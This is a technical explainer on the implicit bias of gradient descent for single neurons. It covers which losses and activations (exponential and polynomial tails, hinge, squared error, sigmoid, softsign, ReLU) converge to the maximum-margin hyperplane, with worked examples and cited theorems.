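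Rosset and colleagues compare directions at equal length, so their argument also applies to w̄(B). Combined with this theorem, it shows that their condition is sufficient for gradient descent to converge to the maximum-margin direction, provided that the loss is convex, differentiable and strictly decreasing to zero and the steps are small enough. In particular, Ji and colleagues obtain the maximum-margin direction for every such loss whose ratio to a·e^(−bu) tends to 1 for some positive a and b.

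### The theorem for super-polynomial tails

Nacson and colleagues analysed gradient descent directly, for losses that need to be convex only at large u. They wrote the pull as e^(−f(u)) and assumed that the loss is analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series) and has four properties.

- Strict monotonicity: the loss is positive and strictly decreasing, and both the loss and its slope tend to zero as u grows.
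- Super-polynomial tail: for every M > 0, the pull is at most u^(−M) once u is large enough. Equivalently, f(u)/log u tends to infinity.
- Asymptotic convexity: the second derivative of the loss is positive for all large enough u.
- Non-oscillatory tail: u f′(u) has a limit, which may be infinite. This excludes functions such as f(u) = u + sin u.

Together the properties imply that u f′(u) tends to infinity, which makes the nearest points dominate the gradient. If one point has signed margin u and another has signed margin cu, where c > 1, the nearer point's pull is larger by the factor e^(f(cu) − f(u)). Once u f′(u) stays above a number K, f(cu) − f(u) is at least K log c. Since this holds for every K, the factor tends to infinity, and the farther point's share of the gradient tends to zero. For the pull u^(−p), by contrast, f(u) is p log u, so the factor is always c^p.

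The four properties hold for the logistic and exponential losses, and for losses with pull e^(−u^ν) for any ν > 0. They also hold for the probit loss, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution and has a tail close to e^(−u²/2). Even the pull u^(−log u) falls fast enough, although it falls more slowly than any exponential. In the two-point example with this pull, w₂/w₁ on the regularisation path is 0.634 when the signed margin of (1, 0) is 10, and 0.525 when it is a million.

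The theorem of Nacson and colleagues is for almost all separable data sets, almost all starting points and any bounded sequence of step sizes. Besides the four properties, it presupposes that

- the total loss tends to zero,
- the weights converge in direction to a vector that separates the data with a positive margin, and
- the gradient also converges in direction.

The theorem identifies the limiting direction as the maximum-margin one but does not prove that the limit exists. For a single neuron with a smooth loss, the lemma of Soudry and colleagues guarantees that the loss tends to zero if the step size is suitable. Convergence in direction is harder to establish, and Nacson and colleagues prove it only for pulls of the form e^(−u^ν) with ν > ¼.

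The later theorem of Ji and colleagues fills much of this gap. Nacson and colleagues show that their four properties imply the condition of Rosset and colleagues. So if the loss is also convex everywhere and the steps are small enough, the weights must converge in direction, and this need not be assumed.

### How bad the limit can be

In the two-point example, the polynomial tail with p = 2 gives a margin about an eighth smaller than the maximum. The reduction can be much larger when many points lie on one side of the best direction. Ji and colleagues construct a data set from n − 1 copies of the point (0.1, 0.1) and a single point (0.6, −0.8), all with label +1. The maximum margin is about 0.136 for every n ≥ 2, because copying a point doesn't change the hard-margin problem. But with the loss u^(−b), the limiting direction has a margin of order n^(−1/(b+1)).

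For the loss 1/u, solving the equation for the limit gives a margin of 0.078 with 100 copies and 0.0096 with 10,000. The copies turn the hyperplane until it nearly touches the single point. With an exponential tail, the single point matches the combined pull of 10,000 copies when its signed margin is smaller than theirs by log 10,000 ≈ 9.2, a difference that becomes negligible as the weights grow. The loss 1/u has pull u^(−2), so the single point's signed margin has to be 100 times smaller than theirs, however large the weights grow.

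Ji and colleagues show that for every convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, any limiting direction has a margin of at least γ²/(2n), where γ is the largest possible margin and the inputs have length at most 1. The limiting hyperplane therefore always separates the data, even when it does not maximize the margin.

But without a condition on the tail, there may be no limiting hyperplane. Ji and colleagues construct a loss that switches between e^(−u) and 1/u infinitely often. The regularisation path turns towards the maximum-margin direction where the loss equals e^(−u) and away from it where the loss equals 1/u. If these stretches are long enough, the path's direction keeps oscillating, and by their theorem the direction of gradient descent can't converge either. The loss is convex, smooth and strictly decreasing to zero, so these properties alone don't guarantee convergence in direction.

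### Losses that stop

The perceptron rule, an older way to train a neuron, goes through the training points one at a time and adds to w any point whose signed margin is not positive. This amounts to gradient descent on one point at a time, with step size 1 and loss max(0, −u), if we count the corner at u = 0 as a mistake. Once w separates the data, every signed margin is positive and the weights stop changing. Ji and colleagues note that the classical analysis of the perceptron guarantees zero errors but gives no reasonable lower bound on the margin.

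In the two-point example, the rule starts from the origin, adds (1, 0) and then (0, 2), and stops at (1, 2) with margin 0.447. If it starts at (0.01, 3), which already separates the points, it makes no updates, and the margin stays at 0.003.

The hinge loss max(0, 1 − u) has slope −1 when the signed margin u is below 1 and slope 0 when it is above 1, so gradient flow stops once every signed margin is at least 1. If gradient flow starts at (0, 3), the point (0, 2) has signed margin 6 and contributes no gradient, so only w₁ grows, and it stops at 1. The final vector is (1, 3), with margin 0.316. More training would not increase the margin, because the loss is exactly zero.

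The same flow started at the origin ends at (1, ½), the maximum-margin solution, but starting at the origin does not guarantee this for other data. For example, the points (1, 0) and (2, 1), both with label +1, have ŵ = (1, 0). At first both points contribute to the gradient, and w moves in the direction (3, 1). At w = (3/7, 1/7) the signed margin of (2, 1) reaches 1, and that point stops contributing. The other point then moves w to (1, 1/7), which is not parallel to ŵ.

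This is consistent with the result of Rosset and colleagues, whose condition the hinge loss meets, because their result is for a loss with a penalty added. Infinitely many vectors have zero hinge loss, and even a tiny penalty selects the shortest of them, which is the hard-margin solution. In the two-point example, adding λ‖w‖² with any λ between 0 and ½ makes (1, ½) the only minimum. Without the penalty, gradient descent typically converges to a minimiser that depends on where it started, as Nacson and colleagues point out. The theorem of Ji and colleagues does not connect the two problems here, because it requires a loss that is always above zero.

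### Squared loss with target 1

With a linear output, the squared loss for each point is ½(1 − u)², where u is the point's signed margin. Its slope, u − 1, is positive when u > 1, so the loss penalises points for being too far on the correct side, and their contribution to each gradient step moves the weights in a direction that reduces u.

On the points (1, 0) and (0, 2), gradient descent still finds the maximum-margin hyperplane. It converges to (1, ½), the only vector that gives both points signed margin 1. This vector is the hard-margin solution because both points are support vectors.

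Now add the point (3, 3), also with label +1. Its signed margin under (1, ½) is 4.5, so it is far from the hyperplane and leaves the hard-margin solution unchanged. But no vector gives all three points signed margin 1, and gradient descent now converges to the least-squares compromise. The condition that the gradient is zero gives

10w₁ + 9w₂ = 4, 9w₁ + 13w₂ = 5,

and hence w = (1/7, 2/7). This has the direction (1, 2) and a margin of 0.447, half the best possible.

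The result gets worse if the third point is even easier to classify. For a third point (k, k), the least-squares solution has

w₁ = (4 + 4k − k²)/(4 + 5k²),

which is negative for k ≥ 5. With the point (5, 5), the neuron misclassifies (1, 0), although the data are still separable and the maximum-margin direction is still (1, ½). So squared loss with a linear output does not guarantee even zero training errors on separable data.

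### When every point is a support vector

If the training points are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as points, some vector gives all of them signed margin exactly 1. Gradient descent on the squared loss from w = 0 then converges to the shortest such vector, the minimum-norm interpolator. This happens because each step adds multiples of training points, so w stays in their span, which contains only one interpolating vector.

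This vector equals the hard-margin solution whenever its coefficients are non-negative. Its coefficients are the α_i in α₁x₁ + … + α_n x_n. If K is the matrix of all products x_i·x_j, the signed margins are all 1 exactly when Kα is the vector of ones, so α = K⁻¹1. The KKT conditions hold if no α_i is negative. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) proved that every training point is a support vector with a positive coefficient if and only if every entry of K⁻¹1 is positive.

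The points (1, 0) and (2, 1) fail the test because their coefficients are 3 and −1. Squared loss leads to (1, −1), which has margin 0.707, while the maximum is 1. Linear independence of the points therefore does not guarantee that squared loss leads to the maximum margin.

Hsu and colleagues also give an equivalent test that explains why high dimension helps. All points are support vectors exactly when each point has a signed margin below 1 under the minimum-norm interpolator of the other points. In the failing example, the interpolator of (1, 0) alone is (1, 0), which gives (2, 1) a signed margin of 2.

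Suppose the labels are fixed and the d inputs are independent standard normal variables. When d is much larger than n, the points are nearly orthogonal and have squared length close to d, so the interpolator of the other points has length about √(n/d). The signed margin of the omitted point is then normal with standard deviation about √(n/d). The largest of n such margins is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. This maximum stays below 1 if d exceeds about 2n log n, or about 13,800 inputs for 1,000 points.

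This rough calculation agrees with the theorems. According to Hsu and colleagues, Muthukumar and colleagues proved that d of order n log n suffices in this setting. Ardeshir and colleagues later showed that this order is also necessary and located the transition near 2n log n.

If the inputs have different variances v₁, …, v_d, the number of inputs matters less than two effective dimensions:

d₂ = (Σv_j)²/Σv_j², d_∞ = Σv_j / max v_j.

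Both d₂ and d_∞ equal d if the variances are equal, and both are small if a few inputs have most of the variance. For independent inputs with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Hsu and colleagues proved that all points are support vectors with high probability when d₂ is much larger than n and d_∞ is much larger than n log n. The earlier result required d₂ to be much larger than n² log n and d_∞ to be much larger than n^(3/2) log n. The labels may depend on the inputs and need not be noisy.

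An experiment with 32 training points and 32,769 trigonometric features illustrates that effective dimension matters. When the features were weighted so that d₂ was about 108 and d_∞ about 22, all 32 points were support vectors and the two solutions coincided. Another weighting kept the number of features the same but reduced d₂ to 3.2 and d_∞ to 2.2. Only 18 points were then support vectors, and the solutions visibly differed.

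*New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) extended such results to kernel methods, which separate the data after mapping them to many, possibly infinitely many, features. Its conditions apply to Fourier features, among others, and to many settings that the earlier theorems do not cover.

In this regime, a neuron trained on squared loss from zero weights ends at the same hyperplane as one trained on logistic loss. The loss 1/(1 + u) can lead to a different hyperplane. In the two-point example, where both points are support vectors, it leads to the direction (1, 0.794).

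## Does a sigmoid neuron trained on squared error find the maximum-margin hyperplane?

A sigmoid neuron trained on squared error finds the maximum-margin hyperplane if gradient descent classifies every training point correctly, but it may not do so even when the data is separable. For correctly classified points, squared error behaves much like cross-entropy, because each point's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its signed margin grows. Unlike with cross-entropy, the contribution also shrinks towards zero for badly misclassified points. Gradient descent can therefore leave such a point on the wrong side of the hyperplane forever, depending on the starting weights.

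### The composed loss

Suppose that the target is 1 for label +1 and 0 for label −1. The error is then 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z) in the first case and σ(z) in the second. Both equal σ(−u), where u is the signed margin, so the composed loss is

ℓ(u) = σ(−u)² = 1/(1 + e^u)².

This is ¼ for a point on the hyperplane, and it approaches 1, but never exceeds it, as the point moves farther onto the wrong side. Since the sigmoid has slope σ(u)σ(−u), the pull is

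|ℓ′(u)| = 2σ(u)σ(−u)².

The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to u has magnitude σ(−u). Squared error multiplies this by twice the slope of the sigmoid, which is close to zero when u is far from zero in either direction.

| Signed margin u | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.00009 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.013 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.185 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
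| 2 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.00009 |

The pull reaches its maximum of 8/27 ≈ 0.296 at u = −log 2. For large positive u it is close to 2e^(−2u), a tight exponential tail with a = c = 2. For large negative u it is close to 2e^(−|u|), which violates the assumption of Soudry and colleagues that the slope does not vanish at minus infinity.

Only one step in the proof of their lemma fails. With a small enough step size, each point's contribution to the gradient still tends to zero, but its signed margin can now go to minus infinity instead of plus infinity. Each point's loss therefore tends to either 0 or 1, and the total loss converges to the number of points that stay misclassified.

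If that number is zero, the neuron converges to the maximum-margin hyperplane. From some step on, all signed margins are positive, so the loss at negative u no longer matters and we can replace it there by its tangent line at u = 0, which has slope −¼. The modified loss satisfies the assumptions of the theorem, so w(t) grows like ½ŵ log t and its direction tends to that of ŵ.

It follows that if the total loss ever falls below 1, it must converge to 0, because with small enough steps it never rises. The total loss at w = 0 is n/4, so a neuron that starts from zero weights always finds the maximum-margin hyperplane if there are at most four training points. With exactly four, the loss starts at 1 and the first step lowers it. In the two-point example the loss starts at ½, so the neuron ends at (1, ½), as it does with cross-entropy.

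Raudys (1998), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers*, described how the boundary of a sigmoid neuron changes as its weights grow. Under certain conditions, it matches the boundaries of seven known classifiers in turn. The first assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean, and the last is the maximum-margin classifier. When the neuron starts from zero weights, all points have pull ¼, so the first step is proportional to the sum of the reflected points. For classes of equal size, this sum is proportional to the difference between the class means, which gives the weight direction of the first classifier.

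### A point that stays misclassified

Take the points a = (1, 0) and b = (−3, 1), both with label +1. The vector (1, 4) gives both points signed margin 1. It is the hard-margin solution because (1, 4) = 13a + 4b and both coefficients are positive. Its margin is 1/√17 ≈ 0.243.

Now start gradient flow at w = (3, 0), where a has signed margin 3 and b has signed margin −9. Under squared error, the pull of a is P_a ≈ 0.0043 and the pull of b is P_b ≈ 0.00025. The weights move according to

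dw₁/dt = P_a − 3P_b, dw₂/dt = P_b.

The signed margin of b, w₂ − 3w₁, changes at the rate 10P_b − 3P_a ≈ −0.010. Since b is already on the wrong side, it moves farther from the hyperplane, and its pull weakens.

This never reverses, because the ratio P_b/P_a never rises above its starting value of 0.058. By the exponential approximations at both ends, the ratio is about 2e^(w₂−3w₁) divided by 2e^(−2w₁), or e^(w₂−w₁). The exact ratio is larger by a factor of at most 1.16 as long as w₁ ≥ 3. The exponent w₂ − w₁ changes at the rate 4P_b − P_a, which is negative whenever the ratio is below ¼. The ratio starts below ¼, so w₁ grows and w₂ − w₁ falls.

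In the long run w₁ grows like ½ log t, while w₂ levels off near 0.06. The weights converge in direction to (1, 0), which classifies a correctly and b incorrectly. The total loss starts at 1.002 and falls towards 1. Longer training does not help, even though the data are separable and the gradient is never zero.

With the logistic loss at the same starting point, the pull of a is 0.047 and the pull of b is 0.9999. The signed margin of b then rises at a rate of 9.9, and the theorem guarantees that the direction converges to (1, 4). Training on squared error also converges to this direction if it starts from the origin, where the total loss is ½.

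The failure depends on how far b is from the hyperplane compared with a. If a has signed margin m and b has signed margin −km, their pulls are about 2e^(−2m) and 2e^(−km). As the weights grow, b loses influence relative to a if k > 2, and here k = 3. *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks* (Wittner and Denker, 1988) gives an earlier two-point example of this kind of failure, but with targets outside the activation's range. The error of a correctly classified point then does not tend to zero, so its pull shrinks only as fast as the sigmoid's slope, and the failure occurs for any k > 1.

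With more points, the failure can occur even when the weights start at zero. Suppose the training set has 40 copies of a and one copy of b. At the origin every point has the same pull, so the copies of a together pull 40 times as hard as b. Because the sigmoid is not a pure exponential, the ratio of b's pull to theirs can rise, but by a factor of at most 8, from 1/40 to 0.2. This is still below ¼, so w₁ again grows, w₂ − w₁ falls, and b stays misclassified. Under the logistic loss, the 40 copies do not affect the limit.

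A badly misclassified point that does reach the correct side can take a long time to get there. If b were the only training point, gradient flow from (3, 0) would need about 407 units of time to raise its signed margin to zero under squared error, and about 1 unit under the logistic loss. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1995), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, call such parts of the error surface flat regions. They occur under squared error for any bounded activation with finitely many maxima and minima. With cross-entropy, the error of a sigmoid neuron is flat only near its global minimum.

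### Targets inside the output range

People often trained sigmoid neurons with targets such as 0.1 and 0.9, because the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. For these targets the composed loss is (0.9 − σ(u))², which has its minimum at u = log 9 ≈ 2.2. The slope is positive beyond the minimum, as with squared loss and a linear output, but it shrinks toward zero for points that are very far out, so it usually takes many such points to do harm.

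For example, adding 100 copies of (10, 10) to the two-point example leaves the data separable and the maximum-margin direction at (1, ½). Gradient flow from the origin quickly brings the signed margin of the copies, 10(w₁ + w₂), to about 2.2 and keeps it there, because a further increase would raise the error of all 100 copies. This keeps w₁ + w₂ near 0.22. Along that line, moving weight from w₁ to w₂ raises the signed margin of (0, 2) twice as fast as it lowers that of (1, 0). The flow ends near (−0.11, 0.34), which misclassifies (1, 0).

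With targets 0 and 1, every training point in the same data adds a non-negative amount to both weights. Starting from the origin, all signed margins therefore keep growing, and the weight vector's direction tends to (1, ½).

Several researchers found failures of this kind in the late 1980s, when many believed that gradient descent could fail only in networks with hidden layers. Wittner and Denker used many pairs of points to hold the weights near a position that misclassified one further point. Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1988), in *Gradient descent fails to separate*, proved that the minimum of the squared error can fail to separate two separable classes. In some of their examples, this happens even though the error has no local minimum besides the global one.

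*Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed* (1989) gives further cases. In one, the error has a unique minimum, and that minimum misclassifies some points, so gradient descent fails from every starting point. In another, four points in the plane produce local minima, and gradient descent converges to them from a large region of starting weights. Since all the data sets are separable, the perceptron rule would classify every point correctly.

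### Local minima with targets at the limits

If the data are separable and the targets are exactly the limits of the activation, the gradient is never zero, so there are no local minima. Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, pointed out that the construction of Brady and colleagues depends on excluding such targets. They instead used targets at the limits and found a local minimum on a non-separable set of 125 examples whose input entries are all +1 or −1.

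Their neuron has five weights and a tanh activation, with targets +1 and −1. This is equivalent to a sigmoid neuron with doubled inputs, apart from a constant factor in the loss. Eighty of the examples are copies of five input vectors, each appearing 15 times with one label and once with the other. For each vector, the squared error is lowest when the equivalent sigmoid neuron assigns 15/16 to the more common label. The five vectors are linearly independent, so a single weight vector achieves this for all of them.

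The other 45 examples are identical, and the neuron misclassifies them at this weight vector with a signed margin of about −13.5 in sigmoid units. The pull of each is then about 0.0000026, so adding all 45 to the training set hardly moves the minimum. But they add almost 45 to the loss, if a completely wrong example counts as 1. The total at the local minimum is about 49.7, compared with 31.25 at zero weights. A neuron trained from nearby would therefore stay at weights much worse than no training at all. Sontag and Sussmann did not know whether a substantially smaller example with binary inputs exists.

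Auer and colleagues used the same mechanism to show that, for n examples with d inputs, the squared error of a sigmoid neuron can have ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. The error can therefore have 25 local minima for ten examples with two inputs, and ten billion for a hundred examples with ten inputs.

The construction begins with a neuron that has a single weight w and two training examples, input 10 with target 0.55 and input 0.7 with target 0.25. The first example's error is smallest at a small positive w. The second example's error is zero at w = −1.57, where the neuron's output for the first example is almost exactly 0 and that example's error is nearly flat. The sum of the two errors therefore has a local minimum near w = −1.57, as well as one near w = 0.01.

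Adding examples at increasingly different scales gives one minimum per example. With d weights, each weight can have its own set of ⌊n/d⌋ examples in which all the other inputs are zero. The total error is then a sum of d separate functions, one per weight, and every combination of their minima is a minimum of the sum. The theorem holds for any non-constant activation and any loss whose composition is continuous and bounded. Auer and colleagues left open whether the number of minima also grows exponentially for natural data.

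### When some weight vector has zero error

No weight vector gives zero error on the examples in that construction. Auer and colleagues proved that this property is essential to it. If the activation never decreases, the loss never falls as the output moves away from the target, and some finite vector w₀ has zero total error, then the error never decreases along any straight line leading away from w₀. Every local minimum therefore also has zero error.

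This has a useful consequence for gradient flow. The slope of the error in the direction away from w₀ is never negative, so the velocity −∇L(w) satisfies

−∇L(w)·(w − w₀) ≤ 0,

which means that the distance from w to w₀ never increases. The weights can't go to infinity.

The theorem does not rule out the counterexample with a and b. With targets 0 and 1, the error on separable data can get arbitrarily close to zero but cannot reach it at any finite w. A theorem about local minima would not help either, because the example has none. Gradient flow fails here because the weights go to infinity in the wrong direction. Moving along (1, 4) would lower the error of both points from any w, but gradient flow follows the steepest descent at its current position, which in this example leads towards (1, 0).

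Sontag and Sussmann made zero error attainable by counting no error for outputs beyond a cutoff, such as 0.75 for label +1 and 0.25 for label −1, the values in Sontag's 1989 newsgroup post *BP, local minima, perceptrons*. With these values, the composed loss is (0.75 − σ(u))² for u below log 3 ≈ 1.1, and zero above. They proved in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do* (1991) that with such a loss, gradient flow on separable data reaches a separating weight vector in finite time from any starting point.

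The inequality above gives a short proof. Let w₀ be the hard-margin solution multiplied by log 3, so that every point has zero error at w₀. The distance from w to w₀ never increases, so the weights stay in a bounded region. In that region the signed margins are bounded below, so the pull of a misclassified point stays above some positive constant. The loss therefore falls at least at a fixed rate while any point is misclassified. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the total time with a misclassified point is finite.

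In the counterexample, the neuron's output for a is 0.95 at the start, so the cutoff keeps a from affecting the weights. Only b then moves them, slowly at first.

The cutoff also prevents the neuron from reaching the maximum margin in general. Once every signed margin is at least log 3, the loss is zero and the weights stop changing, as they do with the hinge loss. In the two-point example, gradient flow from (0, 3) leaves w₂ unchanged and raises w₁ towards 1.1. The final margin is 0.344, compared with a maximum of 0.894. With targets 0 and 1 and no cutoff, the same start leads to the maximum margin, because both weights keep growing.

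If the data are not separable, the cutoff does not remove the bad local minima. Sontag and Sussmann contrast this with a linear neuron, for which the same kind of loss is convex and has no such minima even on non-separable data.

### Matching the loss to the activation

Another remedy is to use a loss that keeps the pull of misclassified points from fading. Wittner and Denker call a loss well formed if it is differentiable and bounded below, its slope is never positive, and the pull is at least some ε > 0 for every u ≤ 0. They proved that gradient flow with a well-formed loss always reaches a separating vector if one exists. As long as a point is misclassified, the weights move at least a fixed amount per unit of time along any chosen separating direction. Their speed and the rate at which the loss falls therefore both have positive lower bounds. This can't continue forever, because the loss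 is bounded below.

Cross-entropy with a sigmoid is well formed because its pull is at least ½ for every u ≤ 0, but squared error with a sigmoid is not well formed.

Auer and colleagues describe a general way to construct a suitable loss. For an increasing, differentiable activation φ, the matching loss between a target y and an output φ(z) is

∫ (φ(s) − y) ds, from s = φ⁻¹(y) to s = z.

The derivative of the matching loss with respect to the pre-activation z is φ(z) − y, the output minus the target. It does not include the slope of the activation, which causes the flat regions under squared error. The second derivative is φ′(z), which is never negative, so the total loss is a convex function of the weights and every local minimum is global. The matching loss is half the squared error for the identity and cross-entropy for the sigmoid.

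The steeper surface also speeds up training. Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988) compared the two losses in simulations of layered networks and found that the networks learned much faster with relative entropy, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant.

However, convexity does not ensure that the neuron reaches the maximum margin. With target 1 and an activation φ that rises towards 1, the pull under the matching loss is 1 − φ(u), so its tail depends on how quickly φ(u) approaches 1.

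### An activation that saturates slowly

The softsign activation, φ(u) = u/(1 + |u|), has the same general shape as tanh and also rises from −1 to 1. But it approaches its limits only at a polynomial rate, since 1 − φ(u) = 1/(1 + u) for u ≥ 0. With targets +1 and −1, the squared error of a correctly classified point is

ℓ(u) = 1/(1 + u)²,

and its pull is 2/(1 + u)³. This is the polynomial tail with p = 3, apart from a factor of 2 that only changes the speed of training. The two-point example therefore ends at the direction (1, 0.707), with margin 0.816 instead of 0.894. A sigmoid neuron with the same loss and data reaches (1, ½).

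More generally, suppose 1 − φ(u) shrinks like u^(−k) and the slope of φ shrinks like u^(−k−1). Under squared error, the pull is twice the product of these two quantities, so it shrinks like u^(−(2k+1)). Softsign and (2/π) arctan(u) both have k = 1 and lead to the same direction. If 1 − φ(u) shrinks exponentially, as it does for the sigmoid and tanh, the pull also shrinks exponentially.

Replacing squared error by the matching loss makes the direction worse for softsign. The pull becomes 1/(1 + u), and the two-point example then ends at (1, 1), with margin 0.707. (For a target of exactly 1 the matching loss itself is infinite, but its gradient is not, so gradient descent can still use it.)

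| Activation and loss | Pull at large positive u | Pull at large negative u | Limit in the two-point example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, cross-entropy | e^(−u) | 1 | (1, 0.5) |
| Sigmoid, squared error | 2e^(−2u) | 2e^(−\|u\|) | (1, 0.5) |
| Softsign, squared error | 2/u³ | 4/u² | (1, 0.707) |
| Softsign, matching loss | 1/u | 2 | (1, 1) |

But slow saturation can help with separation. Suppose a softsign neuron with squared error is trained on the points a = (1, 0) and b = (−3, 1), starting from weights (3, 0), where the sigmoid neuron fails to separate them. The pulls of a and b are 0.031 and 0.038, so the signed margin of b rises. The total loss starts at 3.67. With targets +1 and −1, the loss on a point tends to 4 as its signed margin goes to minus infinity, so neither point can stay misclassified. But the weights tend to the direction (1, 4.48) instead of the maximum-margin direction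 (1, 4), and the margin is 0.218 instead of 0.243.

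## What does a ReLU or leaky ReLU neuron converge to?

A ReLU neuron generally doesn't converge to the maximum-margin hyperplane, even if it classifies every training point correctly. The ReLU outputs zero for every negative pre-activation, so moving correctly classified negative points farther from the hyperplane doesn't lower the loss. At best, gradient descent maximises the distance to the positive points alone. It can also leave some positive points misclassified forever, or stop before the neuron has learned anything. A leaky ReLU neuron avoids these failures on separable data, but it requires a larger signed margin for negative points than for positive ones, so it often doesn't converge to the maximum-margin hyperplane either.

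### How the ReLU changes the loss

In *When Will Gradient Methods Converge to Max-margin Classifier under ReLU Models?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied a single neuron with the loss exp(−yσ(w·x)), where σ(z) = max(0, z). The neuron still assigns classes by the sign of w·x. It is active on a point x if w·x is positive and inactive otherwise.

The loss now treats the two classes differently, so we can't reflect the negative points through the origin and drop the labels. In this section, each point keeps its original coordinates and label. The signed margin u is still y(w·x).

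| Point | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, classified correctly | e^(−u), below 1 | e^(−u) |
| Positive, misclassified | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, classified correctly | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, misclassified | e^(−u), above 1 | e^(−u) |

A positive point affects the weights only while the neuron classifies it correctly, and a negative point only while the neuron misclassifies it. With the logistic loss, the points' gradients have different sizes, but they are still zero for misclassified positive points and correctly classified negative points.

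Suppose w points in a direction that makes the neuron active on k of the n training points, and all k are positive. As w grows along this direction, the average loss tends to 1 − k/n. The lowest possible limit is n₋/n, where n₋ is the number of negative points, and the loss approaches it only if the neuron is active on every positive point. If the neuron is inactive on some positive points, the loss levels off at a higher value, and small changes of direction may not lower it because those points contribute no gradient. Xu and colleagues call such directions asymptotic local minima. If k = 0, the loss is exactly 1 and the gradient is zero.

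From this they derived four possible outcomes for gradient descent with a small constant step size on separable data:

- The neuron classifies all points correctly, and w converges in direction to the maximum-margin direction of the positive points alone.
- The neuron stays active on only some of the positive points, and w converges in direction to the maximum-margin direction of those points.
- The neuron becomes inactive on every point, and training stops after finitely many steps.
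- The neuron alternates forever between classifying all points correctly and misclassifying some, and the direction of w does not converge.

In the first two cases, the error in the direction is at most of order log log t / log t. This follows from the theorem for linear neurons, because once the set of active points stops changing, the neuron behaves like a linear neuron trained on those points. A calculation below shows that the fourth outcome is wrong as stated.

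### The margin of one class

For the positive point (1, 0) and the negative point (−½, 1), the maximum-margin direction is (1, −½), and both points lie at distance 0.894 from the hyperplane.

A ReLU neuron whose weights start at (1, 0) is active only on the positive point. Every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 0), so the weight direction never changes. The final hyperplane is at distance 1 from the positive point but only 0.5 from the negative one. If the negative point were at (−0.01, 1), the neuron would end at the same hyperplane, only 0.01 from that point.

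If we swap the labels so that (−½, 1) is the positive point, the neuron converges to the direction (−½, 1) instead, and the margin is 0.447. The maximum-margin hyperplane is the same for both labellings. With a ReLU neuron, the choice of which class to call positive also determines which class gets the large margin.

The ReLU neuron finds the maximum-margin hyperplane if it is active on all the positive points and no negative point influences the hard-margin solution. For example, with positive points (1, 0) and (−1, 1) and negative point (−1, −1), the hard-margin solution is (1, 2), which gives the positive points a signed margin of 1 and the negative point a signed margin of 3. Gradient flow converges to this direction from any start at which the neuron is active on both positive points and inactive on the negative one.

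### Points and neurons that stop learning

A ReLU neuron can also fail on the same three points. If gradient descent starts at w = (1, 0), the neuron is active only on the point (1, 0). Each step adds a positive multiple of (1, 0) to w, which pushes the pre-activation of (−1, 1) further below zero. The neuron therefore misclassifies (−1, 1) forever, and the average loss tends to 2/3 instead of 1/3.

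This failure can occur even when the neuron starts out classifying every point correctly. Suppose the training set has 20 copies of (1, 0), and gradient flow starts at (0.5, 1). The copies raise w₁ so quickly that the pre-activation of (−1, 1), which is w₂ − w₁, falls from 0.5 to zero. From then on, this point contributes no gradient, so its pre-activation can't become positive again. With one copy of each point, gradient flow from the same start converges to the maximum-margin direction.

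If a ReLU neuron is inactive on every training point, the gradient is zero and the weights never move. This includes starting at w = 0, unless one defines the slope of the ReLU at zero to be positive.

The neuron can also become inactive during training. Take the earlier example with positive point (1, 0) and negative point (−½, 1), and start at (−1, 1). The neuron is active only on the negative point, so w moves in the direction (½, −1), which reduces that point's pre-activation. Gradient flow reaches (−0.4, −0.2), where the pre-activation of the negative point is zero and that of the positive point is −0.4. Training stops there because neither point contributes to the gradient.

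For these two points, no starting direction leads to the maximum-margin direction. In 18% of starting directions, the neuron is inactive on both points from the beginning. In another 25%, the negative point moves the weights until the neuron is inactive on both. From the remaining 57%, gradient flow converges to (1, 0).

### Does the direction really fail to converge?

The fourth outcome concerns data for which the maximum-margin direction of the positive points misclassifies some negative point. Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction of gradient descent then has no limit, and their later journal version repeats this, but the conclusion doesn't follow from their argument. They argue that gradient descent can't settle among the correct classifiers, because it would then converge to a direction that is not one of them. If it can't settle among the incorrect classifiers either, it must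 alternate between the two regions. But the regions share a border, and the direction can converge to a point on that border while the weights keep crossing it.

This happens with the positive point (1, 0) and the negative point (1, 1), which satisfy the conditions of their own example of oscillation. The maximum-margin direction is (1, −2). Let z = w₁ + w₂ be the pre-activation of the negative point, and use the total loss, since averaging only halves the step size. One step of gradient descent is

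- w → w + ηe^(−w₁)(1, 0), if z ≤ 0;
- w → w + ηe^(−w₁)(1, 0) − ηe^z(1, 1), if z > 0.

If gradient descent starts at (1, −2), which already has the maximum-margin direction, only the positive point contributes to the gradient, so w₁ rises and w₂ stays at −2. When w₁ passes 2, z becomes positive for the negative point, and the neuron misclassifies it.

The next step lowers both weights by about η and z by about 2η, which makes the neuron inactive on the negative point again. Then w₁ slowly rises by about 2η until z is positive again. Over the cycle, w₁ gains about η and w₂ loses about η.

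The cycles never stop, because if the negative point stayed inactive, w₁ would grow without bound while w₂ stayed fixed, and z would eventually become positive. So the predicted label of the negative point flips infinitely often. But z stays between roughly −2η and η, while w₁ grows without bound. Since w₂ = z − w₁, the ratio w₂/w₁ tends to −1, and the direction converges to (1, −1)/√2.

The oscillation becomes rarer and smaller as training goes on. With η = 0.1, a cycle takes about 300 steps when w₁ is near 5 and about 44,000 when w₁ is near 10. In each cycle, the neuron misclassifies the negative point after only one of the steps. The hyperplane turns back and forth by about 1.1 degrees per cycle when w₁ is near 5, and half as much when w₁ is near 10.

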